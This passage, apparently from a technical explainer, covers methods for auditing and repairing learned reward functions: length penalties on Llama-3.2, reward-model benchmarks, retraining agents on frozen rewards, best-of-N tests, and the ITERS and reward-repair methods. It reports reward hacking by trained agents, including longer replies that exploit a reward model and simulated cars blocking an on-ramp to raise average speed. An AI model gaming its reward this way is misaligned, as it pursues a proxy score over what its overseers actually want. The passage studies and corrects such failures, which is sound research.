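To show substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on scores from a Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ from the score for every 100 tokens in a reply, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds. The table compares the runs at λ = 0 with those at λ = 8.

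| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The experiment detected no change in accuracy on a multiple-choice test or in the model's tendency to give in to users. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. An audit of length alone would have counted this as a success.

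Part of the explanation may be that hedging takes words. At λ = 8, a hedging phrase of a dozen tokens lowers the reward by about 1 point. But stated confidence rose only a little compared with the loss of accuracy, and the results don't show that the penalty ruled out hedging altogether. The results come from one language model and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a length correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues had published in 2025, using five reward models. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models penalized length after the correction, three of them more strongly than they had favored or penalized it before. In one case, choosing replies by the corrected reward lowered accuracy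 on grade-school math problems by 3.6 percentage points.

### What published fixes and benchmarks report

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough reported evidence to certify that it worked. For five methods, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these it fell only in the new tests. Another 12 had a reported improvement, measured on a trained or optimized policy, but no report of the effect on a stated list of other features. For the remaining 13, there was no measurement of how true reward changed on a policy's replies.

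Benchmarks for reward models have the same gap. They usually measure how often a model ranks the best of several stored replies first. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared its scores with training results and found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies performed significantly worse when they and the reward model came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed from the reward model's. That fits the theorem, in which changing only the reference model changes the outcome.

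Other results also indicate that a high benchmark score is a weak guarantee. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its score on the original RewardBench. A policy trained on the paper's 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer replies, while reply lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

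In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used reward models to label training pairs for Llama-3-8B. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on both benchmarks, and training on its labels gave a length-adjusted win rate of 40.6 percent against a stronger chatbot. Training on labels from a 2-billion-parameter reward model gave 41.9 percent when the researchers held constant the activity of its neurons associated with length, bold text and similar features. Accuracy still matters, as the RoboReward results showed, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular strategy will survive training.

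### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

A more direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and judge the result by the true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that researchers usually judge a reward by the agent they trained alongside it. That agent supplies the clips that people compare, and the reward keeps changing as the agent learns. The agent could have learned a necessary strategy under an early version of the reward and kept it even though the final version no longer supports it.

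In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of collecting clips, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Training the original agents longer improved their performance but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, and the researchers suspect that the reward therefore gave poor guidance on the clumsy movements a new agent starts with.

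McKinney and colleagues' second experiment used a gridworld with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room. A single neural network sometimes gave an outer cell more reward than any inner cell. With one network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the fault.

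The two failures may have different causes. In the gridworld, McKinney and colleagues computed each new policy with a solver, so poor training can't explain the result. In HalfCheetah, they trained the new agents by trial and error, and the best policy under the reward may have run well even though the agents never learned it.

*EvIL* (2024) found similar failures with rewards learned from demonstrations. New agents earned negative true reward on a simulated four-legged robot and stopped improving too early on three others. Averaging several reward models and periodically restarting the policy while learning the reward gave much better results. Adding a shaping term helped further, and the new agents matched or exceeded the expert on two of the robots. If that term is potential-based, it can't have changed the best policy, so it must have fixed slow or failed learning.

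For language models, the same test can compare several rewards if everything else stays fixed. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained policies on four frozen reward models for 100 steps each, with the same prompts, starting model and settings, and judged the results with separate evaluators. Such a short run takes little compute but can mislead. It would have done so in the logic-puzzle experiment, where heavy abstention on easy puzzles was only temporary.

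### Cheaper tests with planning and best-of-N

If the auditor has a simulator, a planning program can search for a high-scoring sequence of actions without training a policy. In the corridor with b = 0.3, trying all 64 sequences shows that pressing right six times scores highest. In larger tasks, a planner can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. It may find a failing behavior that outscores the working plan, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

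For language models, the cheapest version is best-of-N sampling. The reference model writes N replies to a prompt, and the auditor keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Larger values of N move the selected replies further from the reference model's usual ones. The standard formula for this distance is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.0 for N = 405.

Best-of-N sampling can quickly reveal that a reward model rules out a strategy if the reference model already uses that strategy fairly often. Suppose the reference model asks a question in 30 percent of its replies, and the reward model scores every question below every direct answer. Best-of-N then selects a question only when all N replies are questions. With N = 4, this happens about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴), so the drop from 30 percent would be obvious after a few hundred prompts.

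The test is much weaker for rare strategies. If the reference model asks a question once in 1,000 replies, a batch of 16 contains one only 1.6 percent of the time, and a batch needs about 700 replies for an even chance of containing one. The auditor can avoid this by writing a good question and adding it to each batch. If the question never wins on prompts that call for it, the reward model is undervaluing it.

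Something other than the learned reward also has to judge the selected replies, because the reward's own scores can't show where it is wrong. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) ran best-of-N with three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with N up to 405. As N grew, the scores from all three models rose, and a standard Bradley-Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores of the three. An independent reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the Bradley-Terry model's selections lowest.

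### Telling a bad reward from a weak optimizer

When a new agent fails, the auditor can use the frozen reward to score a trajectory known to succeed, with the same discount factor and ending rule as in training. In the corridor with G = 1, that trajectory is the working plan.

| Reward | What the trained agent does | Agent's learned return | Working plan's learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | Presses right every time | 1.2 | 1.4 |
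| b = 0.3 | Presses right every time | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| b = 0.3 | Alternates left and right | 0.0 | 1.6 |

At b = 0.2, the agent missed a plan that would have earned more reward, so the failure comes from the optimizer. At b = 0.3, the agent that presses right outscores the working plan, so more training would not help.

In the last row, both the training and the reward are bad. The alternating agent earns less than the working plan, so it was poorly trained. The reward is bad because a better optimizer would end up at the locked door. If a known good trajectory outscores the trained agent, training fell short, but the reward may still be unsound.

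If an agent outscores a known successful demonstration, that doesn't prove the learned reward is biased against the necessary strategy, since the demonstration may have been clumsy. A useful next step is to start a new training run from a policy that already succeeds. If training repeatedly leads the policy to abandon the strategy while its learned return rises, the reward is almost certainly the cause.

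### Repairing a reward that rules out the goal

Some methods use the failures of trained agents to correct the reward. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called ITERS. Its simplest test is a five-by-five gridworld in which an agent can step forward or turn on the spot. The faulty reward gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. Turning forever earns 0, and walking to a goal eight steps away earns −8 + 1 = −7, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal.

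ITERS trains the agent for a while and shows the user its highest-scoring episodes. The user marks a stretch of unwanted behavior and explains what was wrong with it, such as four turns in a row. A program then generates thousands of variations that keep that feature and randomize everything else. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user has marked such behavior, and the next round of training subtracts λ times this prediction from the reward.

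The size of the penalty determines which behavior earns more. In a 100-step episode with a penalty of 0.05 per turn, turning the whole time earns −5 and still beats the eight-step walk. With a penalty of 0.1, it earns −10 and loses to the walk. Gajcin and colleagues tested several values of λ in three tasks, each with a reward that left out one penalty.

| Task | Cost left out | Best λ | Average number of stretches marked |
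|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Turning | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway driving | Changing lanes | 2 | 123 |
| Inventory management | Deliveries | 0.5 | 4 |

With these settings, the agents came to behave much like agents trained on the true reward. In the gridworld, smaller values of λ were too weak to fix the problem within 50 rounds, and a larger one worked more slowly. A program simulated all the user feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. ITERS also only penalizes what the agent did wrong, so if several failing behaviors outscore the necessary strategy, the user may have to mark them one after another.

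*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. The method trains a policy on the current reward, and a person chooses between a trajectory from that policy and one from a separate reference policy. From these choices, the method learns a correction to add to the original reward. The correction is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agreed with the person's choice. Where they disagreed, it favors lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the chosen one.

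In the corridor with b = 0.3, one comparison could be enough. The trained agent presses against the locked door five times and earns 1.8, while a reference policy that fetches the key earns 1.6. A person would prefer the reference policy's trajectory. Lowering the reward for each press against the door by 0.05 reduces the trained agent's return to 1.55, and no other failing sequence comes close to 1.6. If both trajectories had come from the trained agent, neither would have included fetching the key, and the comparison could not have revealed the fault.

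Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with faulty hand-written rewards. The traffic-control reward favored average speed, so the self-driving cars blocked a highway on-ramp to keep other vehicles from merging. The insulin reward put too much weight on cost, so it penalized the treatments that were best for patients. Of the four, the insulin reward is the closest to one that undervalues a necessary strategy.

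In every task, policies trained on the repaired reward beat the reference policy and matched or beat those from all the competing methods, including learning a reward from scratch. The method still performed well when the reference policy was random. The results are averages of three runs per task, and the true reward generated all the preference labels.

The researchers then applied the retraining test to the repaired rewards, and new policies with different random seeds learned from them reliably. Longer training gave the same or better results in the traffic-control and pandemic-planning tasks, but it eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task. A repaired reward that passes at one training length can therefore fail at another.

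They also prove that, with unlimited data and noiseless judgments based on regret, the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is valuable if the reference policy already carries out the necessary strategy, but otherwise the theorem doesn't ensure that the repair will recover the strategy.

### What a training test can miss

A training test shows how a reward works with one optimizer in one environment. The gridworld reward that penalized visible goals would have passed such a test in both environments where Michaud and colleagues trained policies on it. By inspecting the reward, they could describe a new environment where it would make an agent fail.

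Inspection can also explain a failure. McKinney and colleagues learned why their new agents left the inner room by plotting the reward over the whole gridworld, which made the cells with falsely high rewards easy to see. The agents' low returns alone would not have shown whether the fault was in those cells or in a badly scored doorway, and the two faults require different data to fix.

An auditor can inspect a reward function before training starts, which matters when training is expensive or when the agent would have to practice on real roads. Scoring a plan that works and a few alternatives takes seconds. If an alternative outscores the best version of the working plan, the auditor can fix the reward before training.
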